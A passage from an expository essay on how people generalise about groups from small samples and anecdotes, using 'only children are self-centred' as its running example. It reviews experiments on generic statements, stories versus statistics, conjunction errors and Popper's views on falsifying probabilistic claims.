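- The possibilities are close together. In an experiment by Griffin and Tversky, participants had to decide whether a trait's rate was 60 or 50 per cent. After ten cases with the trait out of twelve, the median answer was 85 per cent in favour of the higher rate, when 80 was correct. When the alternatives were 60 and 25 per cent, people were much too cautious. Claims that one group of people differs from another often concern modest differences.
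- The new case agrees with what the person already thinks. A speaker who suspects that only children are spoilt may give a spoilt one extra weight.
- The person starts out nearly certain, and the case points the other way. People then tend to forget how good their reasons for the original belief were.

Benjamin's review leaves out beliefs about other people, and in nearly all the experiments it covers, the researchers told participants exactly how they had drawn the sample. Someone generalising from three acquaintances isn't told how they came to know those three people. Benjamin mentions work by Juslin and colleagues suggesting that people tend to overlook how a sample was selected and treat it as representative. If that is right, much of the jumping to conclusions in ordinary life may come from treating a skewed sample as random, even if people then respond to it rather cautiously.

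### A case that readers know to be unusual

Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) tested whether people generalise from a case even when they know it is atypical. According to *Biased sampling*, a page on the persuasion website Changing Minds, participants read a hardship story about a woman on welfare. Some learned that she was typical of people on welfare, some learned that she was atypical, and a control group learned neither. The story shifted participants' opinions of welfare recipients in general even when they had learned that she was atypical. An experiment with a single prison guard had the same result.

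If this result is sound, warning people that an anecdote is atypical may do little to correct the impression it leaves. Listeners need to know whether a case is typical, and everyday speakers rarely tell them. But the participants may have been reasoning sensibly, since a reader who had no idea that anyone on welfare lived like the woman in the story has learned that somebody does, and may reasonably raise a very low estimate a little. Researchers appear to have repeated these experiments far less often than the hospital problem, so it is safer to regard the result as plausible than as settled.

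Nisbett and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which Nisbett and Borgida (1975) told students about a study where people heard what seemed to be a stranger having an epileptic seizure in a nearby room. Most of these listeners never helped, or helped only after a long delay. Learning this did not change the students' predictions about whether a particular participant would help quickly. Students who instead learned about two pleasant-seeming people who had not helped did conclude that helping is generally harder than they had thought.

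### Metals, islanders and students from another university

Richard Nisbett, who worked on both of these experiments, later argued that people are better at this than such results suggest. In 1983 he and his colleagues asked 46 Michigan students to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island and coming across a new bird (the shreeble), a tribe (the Barratos) and a rare element (floridium). Some students read about one example of each, some about three and some about twenty, and every example had the property in question. Each student then estimated what percentage of all shreebles were blue, what percentage of Barratos men were obese, and so on.

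If one piece of floridium conducted electricity or burned with a green flame, the students' most common estimate was that 100 per cent of floridium would do the same. They were just as willing to conclude from one brown-skinned Barratos man that all the men in the tribe were brown. They were more cautious about generalising from one obese man, and their estimates of obesity in the tribe rose with the number of cases. Even with twenty obese men, those estimates were lower than their estimates from one piece of floridium.

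The students' written reasons fit these results. For both properties of floridium, 31 of the 46 said that samples of an element are all alike. For obesity, only 5 said this of the tribe, while 31 mentioned ways in which its members would differ. Among students answering the obesity question, those who thought the Barratos were alike estimated on average that 79 per cent were obese, while those who expected differences estimated 53 per cent. Nearly all the complaints that a sample was too small concerned properties that students expected to vary.

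Probability theory recommends this, since one case is better evidence when members of a kind resemble each other. The study was small, with about 15 students for each sample size, and its imaginary island removed most of what makes real cases misleading, such as the effort of remembering who one has met. Still, the results make it hard to claim that people generalise indiscriminately from one case.

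People seem to expect less variety in groups they do not belong to. Quattrone and Jones (1980) showed Princeton and Rutgers students videotapes of a young man making a choice, such as whether to wait alone or in company. Some students believed he was from their own university, and others believed he was from the other one. The students then estimated what 100 participants in the same situation would have done, and they relied more on his choice when they thought he was from the other university. Nisbett and colleagues repeated this with 115 Michigan students judging men from Michigan and Ohio State. The difference was about the same size but, with fewer participants, did not quite reach significance. They also had some students first list a university's ten most common degree subjects and its most common ethnic and religious backgrounds. After thinking about what its students had in common,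 these students generalised more from one man's choice. Similarly, a speaker with brothers and sisters may well picture only children as more alike than they are.

Nisbett and colleagues also wanted to know why people distrust small samples in some situations and not in others. They told 157 students about David, who is choosing between a small liberal arts college and an Ivy League university. His older friends at the college like it, and those at the university complain about it. David visits each for a day, meets unpleasant people at the college and has a lovely time at the university. Of the students who read this version, 74 per cent recommended the university. In another version, David lists all the classes and places he might visit and picks among them by dropping a pencil on the list without looking. Only 56 per cent of this group recommended the university, and more of them mentioned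 that a single day was a small sample.

Nisbett and colleagues found this ironic, because David's random visits are better evidence than an ordinary day on campus. The pencil made the students notice that David had seen a sample. When students could compare the two versions side by side, most rated the random visits correctly. People rarely get such a reminder in social encounters. One member of the team admitted that he had long believed reports of English rain to be exaggerated, because it drizzled only twice during his ten days in London.

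### Teaching the law of large numbers

If people already have a rough version of the law of large numbers, teaching should be able to improve it. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) tested this in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*. They began from earlier findings that people's use of statistical reasoning depends heavily on the topic. For problems with obvious randomness, such as lotteries, the great majority of answers used statistical ideas. Slightly more than half did for sport and exam results, and only about a quarter did for judgements of what a person or a college course is like, such as a claim that somebody is self-centred.

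In their first experiment, participants answered 18 everyday problems in writing. In one of them, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes a day at a petrol station in Nevada. He loses on the left one, wins on the right one, and decides that an old man who has played both for years is wrong to say that the right one is rigged. To answer well, participants had to point out that Keith had played only a few times, while the old man had played for years. Before the test, some participants read four pages explaining the law of large numbers with red and blue gumballs in an urn, while others studied three worked examples about things that can be measured objectively.

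Across their experiments, both kinds of teaching made statistical answers more frequent and better. Participants who saw only the objective examples improved as much on judgements of character and taste as on problems like the examples, which suggests they had learned a general rule. People with several years of statistics courses also did much better than people with less. In the laboratory, the researchers gave trained participants a strong hint by telling them that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. In their last experiment they avoided this by testing people completely outside the setting of the course, and found that the benefit could persist there.

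Practice without an explicit rule may do less. In *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?*, Bishop, Thompson and Parker (2022) had 100 participants from scientific and social-scientific backgrounds look at samples of different sizes and judge whether two came from the same population. Participants improved at the task, and 38 per cent said they had learned to wait for larger samples. But their scores on a 12-item estimation quiz, taken before and after the task, did not improve.

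Someone who has learned the law of large numbers could still draw wrong conclusions about only children if they found more of them in the same biased way. Fong and colleagues partly foresaw this. They included three problems with large but badly biased samples to see whether trained participants would wrongly criticise the sample size instead of the bias.

### What listeners take a generic to mean

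Most of these participants received a count and gave a percentage, but people rarely exchange such numbers in conversation. A speaker who knows three self-centred only children is more likely to say "only children are self-centred" than to give the number, and the listener has to guess how many only children the speaker means.

Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) tested how people interpret generic statements about invented animals. One group of participants read a generic such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. Another group read that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of lorches had purple feathers and judged whether the generic was true or false. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first group's estimates averaged about 95 per cent, while the average prevalence at which the second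 group judged the generic true was about 70 per cent.

The score of 70 is easy to misread as a threshold. It is the average of the prevalence levels at which a participant answered "true":

| Levels at which the participant accepts the generic | Score |
|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% | 50 |
| 30, 50, 70 and 90% | 60 |
| 50, 70 and 90% | 70 |
| 70 and 90% | 80 |
| 90% only | 90 |
| None | 100 (assigned by the researchers) |

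Someone who accepts the sentence whenever at least half of lorches have purple feathers has an average score of 70. Someone who accepts it at every level scores 50, even though the lowest level they accept is 10. The average is still the right figure to compare with the listeners' estimates, because a listener who knows only that the sentence is true at 50, 70 and 90 per cent, and has no reason to favour one of these, should estimate 70. Listeners answered 95, about 25 points above the average level at which people accept the sentence. Researchers call this gap the generic asymmetry, and it did not appear for sentences with "most".

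Cella and colleagues tested whether the asymmetry extends to groups of people. There was reason to doubt it, because people expect members of a social group to vary more than members of a species. They ran four studies with 665 participants in all, and preregistered them by filing their plans before collecting data. They also added a 100 per cent level to the truth task, so they no longer had to assign scores to people who rejected everything. The asymmetry was as large for invented groups of people as for invented animals.

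Listeners have no experience of an invented group such as lorches, but they do know something about how selfish people tend to be. Inventing the group therefore only partly controls for prior knowledge.

### Why the asymmetry arises

Van Rooij and Schulz explain the asymmetry by representativeness, the idea that Kahneman and Tversky used for the hospital problem. In their view people accept a generic when the feature is distinctive of the group, and a listener then confuses how distinctive a feature is with how common it is. Kochari and colleagues, a team that includes both of them, make a simple version of the acceptance half precise. They turn the relative reading's yes-or-no comparison into a degree of assertability:

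assertability of "*G*s are *f*" = P(*f* | *G*) − P(*f* | the alternatives to *G*)

In the invented region, "only children are self-centred" would have an assertability of 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. A listener who treated self-centredness as distinctive of only children would overestimate the share of them who are self-centred, which is 30 per cent.

Tessler and Goodman's account does not require listeners to be confused, because the threshold varies with context and listeners fill it in from general knowledge. An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a large asymmetry. A listener hears that lorches have purple feathers and thinks of ten kinds of bird. In seven kinds no birds have purple feathers, in one about half do, and in two all do. Before hearing the sentence, the listener would expect 25 per cent of lorches to have purple feathers, the average across the ten kinds.

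If every threshold from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, the chance that a given prevalence lies above the threshold equals that prevalence. The listener should therefore weight each kind by its prevalence. The seven kinds without purple feathers drop out, the half-purple kind has a weight of 0.5, and the two all-purple kinds have a weight of 1 each:

expected prevalence = (0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 0.90

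The speaker accepts the sentence if it would move the listener towards the truth. On hearing it, the listener multiplies the probability of each possible prevalence by that prevalence divided by the original average of 25 per cent. The sentence makes the true figure seem more likely whenever that figure is above 25 per cent, provided the listener already thought it possible. So a reasonable speaker can accept the sentence at a prevalence of 30 per cent, even though a reasonable listener will take it to mean 90 per cent.

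The result depends on purple feathers being nearly all-or-nothing within any kind of bird. Suppose instead that the listener thinks any group of people is equally likely to contain 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent who are self-centred, an average of 30 per cent. After the same weighting, "only children are self-centred" raises that average to 37 per cent. On Tessler and Goodman's account, then, a listener who knows how people vary should not take the sentence to cover nearly all only children, while one who thinks outsiders are all alike will take it to cover many more. The examples of the metal and the islanders showed the same effect with samples instead of sentences.

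The two theories make opposite predictions about dangerous traits. If listeners confuse striking features with common ones, they should give higher estimates for dangerous traits. If they rely on what they know about other kinds, as Tessler and Goodman propose, they should give lower ones, because most dangerous traits are rare. The older evidence that Cella and colleagues review favours Tessler and Goodman. Prasada and colleagues (2013) obtained lower estimates for dangerous generics about familiar kinds, such as "ticks carry Lyme disease". In the experiments in *Generalizing About Striking Properties* (Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Katsos and Stockall, 2019), adults and children expected a new member of an invented species to share a neutral trait more readily than a dangerous one. But the traits had to be suitable for children, such as loving to play with fire, which mostly endangers the creature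 itself.

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie proposed in 2008 that people accept a generic more readily if it describes a danger. According to *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (2026), the reasoning is that failing to avoid something harmful is worse than avoiding something harmless. Cimpian and colleagues found support for this with invented animals. But Tasimi and colleagues (2017) found that in generics about groups of people, participants accepted "are helpful" as readily as "are dangerous".

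Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, ran three preregistered experiments on whether danger makes people more willing to endorse generics. It did, but they concluded that earlier theorists and experimenters may have overestimated the effect. They also surveyed standard examples from the linguistic literature and found that people endorsed some of them less than linguists had supposed. This weakens a common argument, which relies on people agreeing with sentences such as "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus". Van Rooij and Schulz had built danger into their own theory, so they had no obvious motive for finding its effect small.

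### How a claim can grow in retelling

These findings suggest how a modest observation could turn into a sweeping belief even if nobody lies. Suppose Ann knows ten only children.

1. Three of the ten are self-centred, and fewer of Ann's other friends are. She agrees that "only children are self-centred". Participants in the truth task sometimes accepted a generic at 30 per cent, and even at 10.
2. Ann says the sentence to Ben, who knows no only children. It contains no trace of "three out of ten". If Ben interprets it as participants interpreted sentences about invented groups, he will conclude that about 95 per cent of only children are self-centred.
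3. Cara asks Ben how many he means, and he answers "nearly all". He is reporting his belief accurately. Cara now has a claim with a quantity in it, and people tend to take such claims at face value.
4. If Ben just repeats the generic, Cara will arrive at about 95 per cent by herself. The prevalence therefore jumps once, when Ann first speaks, and further repetition does not raise it much.
5. Dan hears the same thing from Ben and from Cara and counts them as two witnesses. His confidence grows, though all of it goes back to Ann's three friends.

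Step 2 causes most of the error, and it has the best experimental support. But the participants who judged whether a generic was true and those who interpreted one were separate groups who did not communicate with each other. It is also easier to agree that a sentence is true when an experimenter asks than to choose to say it. If Ben has a realistic idea of how common self-centredness is, his estimate may rise only from 30 to 37 per cent, as in the calculation above.

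*Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (2025) describes experiments in which people who had learned about an invented group through generics were more likely to use the group's supposed traits as explanations later. Similarly, Ben might explain an only child's rudeness by saying that only children are like that, treating Ann's observation as a cause.

Listeners may also discount sweeping statements. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), participants rated scientific conclusions worded as generics as more generalisable but less credible than the same conclusions in the past tense. Friends may judge each other's remarks differently, but if the pattern carries over, "three of the ten only children I knew were self-centred" would be easier to believe than "only children are self-centred", as well as more accurate.

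## Experiments comparing stories with statistics

A listener may remember the story of an only child at a birthday party long after forgetting a percentage. Whether the story is also more persuasive than the percentage depends on the subject and on how long afterwards researchers measure the listener's opinion.

### Beliefs a day later

Graeber and colleagues asked 985 online participants to estimate the chance that a randomly picked review of a hypothetical product, such as a restaurant, was positive. Participants knew that every share of positive reviews was equally likely, so without further information the best answer was 50 per cent. Each participant judged three products. For one, they read a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they read one randomly selected review, with six or seven sentences about the customer's experience. In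 one such review, a diner called Justin got stale fish and a rude waiter, and decided never to go back. For the third, they received no further information. They gave their estimates immediately and again the next day, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $30.

| | After a statistic | After a story |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift away from 50%, immediately | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
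| Average shift away from 50%, a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of the shift lost in a day | 73% | 32% |
| Participants who recalled the type of information and whether it was favourable | 27% | 61% |

At first, the statistics had slightly more influence than the stories. Both immediate shifts were close to what probability theory recommends, on average 22.0 points for the statistics and 18.7 for a single review, so the first answers give no sign that participants overreacted to the stories. The next day, the stories had more than twice as much influence as the statistics, a reversal the researchers call the story-statistic gap. Since nobody had received new information overnight, they attribute the change to memory.

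Participants also wrote down whatever they could remember about each product. After a story, 45 per cent mentioned details of the customer's experience, while only 7 per cent of those who had seen a statistic could reproduce it. But participants who remembered that they had seen a statistic, and whether it was favourable, kept about as much of their original shift as those who remembered a story. Statistics lost their influence mainly because people could not recall them at all.

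The explanation that Graeber and colleagues propose is that a question brings back memories that resemble it, and that similar memories compete. In their model, when someone searches their memory by association,

chance of finding the right memory = 1 / (1 + total similarity of the competing memories)

where the similarity of each competitor lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that memories of statistics have a similarity of 0.8, because one percentage is much like another, and memories of stories have a similarity of 0.2. With three products, each memory has two competitors, so the chance is 1/2.6 = 38 per cent for a statistic and 1/1.4 = 71 per cent for a story. With six products the chances fall to 20 and 50 per cent. With only one product there is nothing to confuse it with, and both chances are 100 per cent.

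These similarities are invented, but the experimental results matched the model's predictions. When participants saw only one product, the gap in beliefs was close to zero. It widened with three products and again with six, mostly because people forgot the statistics. In another experiment, participants read stories about a café, a restaurant and a bar. When all three stories were about interior design, the one about the bar shifted beliefs by only 1.25 points a day later, and its effect faded faster than when the stories were more varied. Giving a bare number some context helped people remember it. Participants who had to imagine a typical review to go with the information they received remembered that information more often than others did (43 per cent against 33).

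A survey result about only children is easily confused in memory with other percentages a listener has heard, while the child at the party resembles few other memories. Graeber and colleagues add in the published article that a story is easier to recall when its content resembles the prompt, so any mention of only children may bring the party to mind. By the same reasoning, ten stories about selfish only children should be hard to tell apart. That would matter little to someone who only wants to know what only children are like, because all ten suggest that they are selfish. The experiments did not test this. The computer also picked each review at random, so the story that participants remembered was fair evidence, which a friend's anecdote often isn't.

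### Stories that listeners know to be irrelevant

If a listener later learns that the child at the party had two sisters, or that somebody invented the story, the story should no longer count. Musolff and colleagues tested whether people can discard a story in this way. Their 1,500 participants estimated what share of analysts had a good opinion of each of four imaginary companies, again starting from 50 per cent. They saw one analyst's verdict on each company. Two of the verdicts came with a paragraph that, for example, praised the company's leaders. Participants then learned whether each verdict was really about that company. If it was about a different one, they should have gone back to 50 per cent.

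Participants' estimates ended up close to 50 per cent, but stayed an average of 1.3 points towards the discarded verdict when it was bare and 4.2 points when it came with a story. In a further experiment, participants knew before they saw a verdict that it was about another company, and the results were similar, with 0.5 points for a bare verdict and 3.5 for one with a story.

A shift from 50 to about 54 per cent is small, but Musolff and colleagues argue that the correct shift was zero, and that a short, generic story about an imaginary company is a weak example of its kind. However, participants knew nothing else about the company, and the instructions had given them the starting point of 50 per cent a few minutes earlier. People may hold more firmly to beliefs formed over years. The experiment also compared the story with a single analyst's opinion, so it does not show that a discredited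 survey is easier to forget than a discredited story.

The researchers think that a story makes people imagine companies like the one it describes, which changes what they expect. When they learn that the verdict is irrelevant, they discount the verdict but keep the changed expectation. If so, a story that is neither good nor bad news should have little effect. In a test with 750 participants, the story said only that the company made software, had several offices and charged its clients regularly. Estimates stayed 1.7 points from 50 per cent after this story and 0.8 after a bare verdict, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the 95 per cent interval for that difference reached 2.4 points, as large as the difference that persuasive stories had made in writing, so the result fits the theory but does not settle the matter.

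In another experiment, 1,000 participants rated their confidence in their estimates from 0 to 100. Their confidence averaged 41.6 after an irrelevant story and 37.6 after an irrelevant bare verdict, although the story had left them further from the correct answer. They also described each company aloud, and software analysis showed that their tone of voice followed the discarded verdict about twice as strongly after a story as after a bare verdict. Some participants said they had not used the irrelevant story, but their estimates were still about one point away from 50 per cent.

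Musolff and colleagues connect their results with a story Ronald Reagan told from his 1976 presidential campaign onwards about a Chicago "welfare queen" who used several names to collect benefits. Journalists later found that he had greatly exaggerated it, yet it influenced American opinion for decades. The laboratory effect may have contributed to this influence, and so may people's readiness to generalise from an atypical case, which Hamill and colleagues reported. But many people also heard the story repeatedly and never heard the correction.

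Details in a story can also weaken a belief that the evidence supports. In the theft experiment by Albertazzi and colleagues, participants who received a clue that favoured neither suspect often went back to exactly 50:50, even if earlier clues had pointed strongly to one man. The researchers classified 37 per cent of participants as following this pattern. The figure was 22 per cent when they presented the same problem as drawing balls from urns, and only 9 per cent when they kept the theft story but replaced the irrelevant clues with a message saying that there was no new information. The error therefore came mainly from details that looked like evidence, rather than from the story itself.

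### Health, fear and personal stakes

Experiments comparing the persuasiveness of anecdotes and statistics have produced conflicting results for decades. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, pooled 61 papers to find out why. Anecdotes persuaded people more than statistics when the topic was emotionally engaging, meaning that it involved a severe threat, their health or their own interests. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, the topic was not health, or the outcome affected somebody else.

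Booth (2020), in *UTA study*, a university press release about this work, describes the pattern in terms of people who feel anxious and vulnerable. The meta-analysis compares kinds of topic, though, and health topics differ from others in more than the anxiety they cause. If the pattern holds for personal generalisations, statistics should usually be more persuasive than stories about whether only children are selfish, since little depends on the answer, but they may be less persuasive to a parent who is deciding whether to have a second child.

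Medical decisions should suit anecdotes best. *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* (Line, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments on such decisions. In the first, participants read about an invented trial in which vitamin B-12 injections relieved chronic headaches in 87.3 per cent of 1,000 patients. Some also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial who had no side effects but whose headaches continued after the injection. The trial's result already included her among the 12.7 per cent for whom the treatment failed.

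The story of Jamie's failed treatment still made participants rate the treatment as less effective, and made them less willing to try it or give it to their child. A story in which Jamie recovered made no difference when participants also had the trial result. By itself, the recovery story was about as persuasive as the result of the 1,000-patient trial, although participants knew that Jamie had been in a trial and may have assumed that others had recovered too. In the second experiment, adding a success story did not reliably offset the failure story's effect.

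Participants may have thought the researchers must have had a reason for telling them about Jamie. Line and colleagues reject this explanation because the success story had no such effect. Their argument is not conclusive, since participants who knew that the injections worked for 87 per cent of patients would expect a success and could see more significance in a failure.

In the third experiment, with 1,539 participants, the researchers tried a picture of 100 small figures, coloured to show how many patients the treatment helps. One version circled a figure to show that Jamie was part of the trial. The picture improved people's opinion of the treatment in general but did not reduce the effect of Jamie's story.

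The fourth experiment was closer to real decisions. Its 1,408 participants read genuine leaflets about epidurals, hormonal contraceptive coils and tests for the human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer. Some first read an unhappy patient's account, taken from online forums or existing patient materials. The accounts made people somewhat less willing to try or recommend the treatments, but the effect was less than a fifth of its size in the third experiment. The effect on ratings of effectiveness was smaller still, and its interval reached zero. The effects were this small even though the accounts also described pain and other side effects, which gave readers more reason to hesitate than Jamie's did. Long leaflets, and the time spent reading them, may therefore reduce an anecdote's influence more than a picture does. However, the experiments differed in several ways, and Line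 and colleagues did not design them to test this.

A listener can make the same mistake with people as with Jamie. Suppose a good survey has found that 30 per cent of only children are self-centred. Meeting one more self-centred only child should barely raise that estimate, because it already accounts for such people.

### Whether vividness explains the effect

In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and found surprisingly little support for the common view that stories persuade because they are vivid. Experimenters had compared colourful wording with dull wording, text with and without pictures, and films with print, and in most cases the livelier version was no more persuasive. Case histories did often outweigh statistics, but the two differ in more than vividness, and people may neglect a statistic because they do not see how it applies.

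Some of the newer results support Taylor and Thompson. In the experiment with the imaginary companies, half of the participants watched an animated analyst read out the text that the others read for themselves. The extra influence of an irrelevant story was 3.5 points on video and 2.4 in writing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Graeber and colleagues found that recall was 61 per cent for stories in which every detail matched the verdict, 49 per cent for neutral stories and only 27 per cent for statistics. This suggests that a story is easier to recall mostly because it has details that no other memory shares, whether or not they are exciting.

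### Explanations that add detail

A story also tends to explain why things happened, which can make it more convincing but less likely to be true. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. They asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second, but it cannot be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

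Adding a cause or motive could make a description seem more likely. In one experiment, respondents thought it more likely that a man had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than that he had killed an employee, although the second description includes every possible motive. Similarly, "Tom is an only child who never learned to share, and he's self-centred" may sound more convincing than "Tom is self-centred", even in an invented region where 22 per cent of residents are self-centred and only 6 per cent are self-centred only children.

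Some critics reply that respondents took "a bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, or took "probable" to mean "plausible". Such readings probably account for some of the answers. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people which description they would rather bet on, the share who made the mistake fell to a little over half. In a different problem, about heart attacks, about 65 per cent made the mistake when they estimated percentages, but only 25 per cent did when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description. Thinking about a number of people apparently helps respondents see that one group lies inside the other.

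Extra details may be attractive because they make an account more complete. In *Causal Narratives*, Kendall and Charles (2022) borrow from research on jurors the idea that a causal account is more convincing if it explains all the evidence and none of the evidence contradicts it. An account that explains more usually has to assume more, and each assumption without separate evidence is another way for the account to be wrong.

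A flexible enough narrative can also explain any outcome afterwards. Never having to share can explain why an only child is selfish, and never having to fight for a share can explain why one is generous. Someone who would accept either explanation learns nothing from finding that one fits. People also readily find different causes for the same event. Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) asked more than 10,000 American households to explain a historic rise in inflation and received widely varying accounts, many politically charged.

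### Narratives that misread the data

Kendall and Charles tested whether a narrative can mislead people who have all the data in front of them. In one of their experiments, participants chose how often to play blue and how often to play green, after seeing past results like these. Each row was equally common. (The symbols here stand in for the ones in the experiment.)

| Choice | Symbol | Payoff |
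|---|---|---|
| Blue | Star | High |
| Blue | Hash | Low |
| Green | Hash | High |
| Green | Hash | Low |

Blue and green each give a high payoff half the time, so the choice makes no difference. Participants lost money by moving away from an even split.

Some of them then received a piece of advice. It pointed out that the star appears only with blue and that the payoff is always high when the star appears, and it recommended choosing blue more often. Both observations are true, but together they suggest that blue causes the star and the star causes the high payoff. For someone who believes in this chain, blue produces a star half the time, which always pays, and a hash half the time, which pays in one of its three rows:

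believed chance of a high payoff after blue = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 2/3

Green produces only hashes, so its believed chance is 1/3. The data contain no such difference. The star appears only when blue and a high payoff happen to coincide, and it does not cause high payoffs.

A speaker could make the same mistake about only children. Suppose half of all only children and half of all people with siblings are self-centred, but people use the word "spoilt" only for self-centred only children. Then everyone called spoilt is a self-centred only child. "Only children get spoilt, and that makes them self-centred" sounds like a summary of these facts, but they are called spoilt because they are self-centred only children, so being spoilt cannot explain why they are self-centred.

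Other participants received different advice based on the same rows. It recommended green because blue always pays badly when the symbol is a hash. Each narrative generally moved choices in the direction it recommended, although the second did so less reliably. When participants saw both, their choices fell in between. They also compromised when they saw a narrative next to a table of the true results that explicitly recommended an even split. Likewise, a listener who hears both a narrative about only children and a survey that contradicts it may partly believe each.

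Participants leaned towards blue even before receiving any advice. Kendall and Charles asked a new group to write advice for later participants and paid them according to how often readers found it helpful. Most often the advice was correct, but many people wrote false causal narratives, nearly all of the "blue causes the star" type. These writers followed their own advice, and some bid more for the right to share it than people with correct advice did. Among the narratives that participants wrote themselves, readers most often rated the "blue causes the star" type as helpful. False narratives can therefore arise and spread among people who gain nothing by misleading others.

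The colours and symbols kept participants from relying on what they already knew. With a real topic, that knowledge could protect them from a bad narrative or make it more attractive. Most people who hear a narrative about only children also have no table of results to check it against.

### What stories show that averages hide

Stories can contain information that a statistic leaves out. Graeber and colleagues point out that no formula determines how much Justin's account of the restaurant should change a reader's estimate. A bare negative review counts as one case, but stale fish suggests something wrong in the kitchen that would affect other diners on the same evening, while a rude waiter may just have had a bad day. A reader who gives the fish more weight is using the story to work out which features are likely to recur.

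A single percentage also describes only the outcome that somebody chose to measure. The leaflet about contraceptive coils gave a figure of 998 in 1,000 for women using a hormonal coil who will not become pregnant. In the accompanying account, a woman called Jennifer described months of pain and bleeding, which that figure does not cover, although the leaflet did list side effects elsewhere. An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If growing up without siblings made some children more self-centred and others less so, a survey might find no overall difference, even though both kinds of story would be true.

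People may also have reason to persuade with anecdotes even when their listeners are rational. *Anecdotes or Statistics?* (Bardhi and Bobkova, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an advocate who wants to convince sceptical citizens, who respond sensibly to evidence, that a policy will be good for them. In the model, similar people experience similar outcomes, so each citizen learns most from cases like their own. Everyone responds more strongly to a statistic than to an anecdote, but single cases vary more than averages, so an anecdote is more likely to be strikingly favourable. If the advocate needs to convince only a narrow group, the anecdote is the better choice, even though it is less informative.

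Anecdotes can also alert researchers to something nobody has measured. Line and colleagues mention that after the release of the Covid-19 vaccines, more and more women reported changes in their menstrual cycles. Researchers then investigated and confirmed the effect.

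## Why counterexamples seldom refute claims about people

Anyone who says that people without siblings are self-centred will eventually hear about a generous one. Most speakers keep the claim anyway. Some of them are avoiding the evidence, but others are right to keep it, because most readings of the sentence allow exceptions.

### What a single exception contradicts

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a statement belongs to empirical science only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it conflicts with at least one event that we could conceivably observe. His example in *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1983) is "all swans are white", which conflicts with the report that a black swan stood in front of a certain statue in Vienna on the morning of 16 May 1934. The report is false, but the statement is falsifiable because such a swan could have been there. "All only children are self-centred"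 is falsifiable in the same way, since one generous only child would contradict it.

No single case can contradict the claim "Most only children are self-centred." In the invented region, which has 1,200 only children, "most" means at least 601. A critic would have to find 600 who are not self-centred, because after 599 the remaining 601 might all be self-centred. If the claim also covers only children who are not yet born, no finite number of cases is enough. "Only children tend to be self-centred" is at least as hard to contradict.

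Popper recognised in the 1930s that this was a problem for his own theory. Physicists rely on probability claims, but the claim that a coin lands heads half the time is compatible with any finite series of tosses. Even a thousand heads in a row would be extremely improbable but still possible. Popper concluded that scientists can reject such claims only through "a methodological decision to regard highly improbable events as ruled out". He immediately goes on to ask where to draw the line, in a passage that Genin (2022) quotes in *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*.

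Part of Popper's answer was repetition. Mayo (2018), in *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, quotes him as saying that an extremely rare event is not a physical effect, because nobody can reproduce it at will. But if a deviation is reproducible, scientists must reject the probability estimate that led them to expect a different result. Popper's later book gives the example of Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, who fired alpha particles at thin gold leaf and found that about one in 20,000 bounced back. The accepted model of the atom, which spread the positive charge throughout the atom, made this almost unbelievable but not logically impossible. Because the particles kept bouncing back at a steady rate, Ernest Rutherford gave up the model and proposed that atoms have a nucleus.

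The same reasoning works for people. If someone picks 20 only children at random and finds that just five are self-centred, a defender of the claim that most only children are self-centred can blame bad luck. Five or fewer would turn up about 2 per cent of the time even if half of all only children were self-centred. If three more people each pick a fresh 20 and also find five or fewer, the chance of all four results on the same assumption is about one in five million.

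### Where to draw the line

The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that an improbable result is not by itself a reason to reject a claim. If you toss a fair coin a million times, the probability of getting exactly 500,000 heads is only 0.0008, yet no other result would agree better with the claim that the coin is fair.

In 1971 Gillies proposed a more careful rule. An observed result refutes a claim if it belongs to a set of results that meets two conditions. If the claim is true, the whole set must be improbable, and each result in it must be much less probable than the most probable result overall. Suppose a speaker claims that 80 per cent of only children are self-centred, and a critic checks 20 chosen at random. The most probable number of self-centred ones is 16, with a probability of 22 per cent. The results from 0 to 11 have a combined probability of 1 per cent, and even the most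 probable of them, 11, is about thirty times less probable than 16. Eleven or fewer would therefore refute the claim. A more lenient critic might set the limit at 10, and a stricter one at 12.

Genin describes a deeper objection, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman raised and the philosopher Michael Redhead later sharpened. Different rules of this kind can give conflicting results on the same data. Suppose the claim is that exactly half of all only children are self-centred, and the next 20 that a critic meets alternate between self-centred and generous. Ten of the 20 are self-centred, which matches the claim exactly, so a rule based on totals doesn't reject it. But if each case is independent, the chance that 20 people alternate perfectly is about one in 500,000, so a rule based on their order does reject it.

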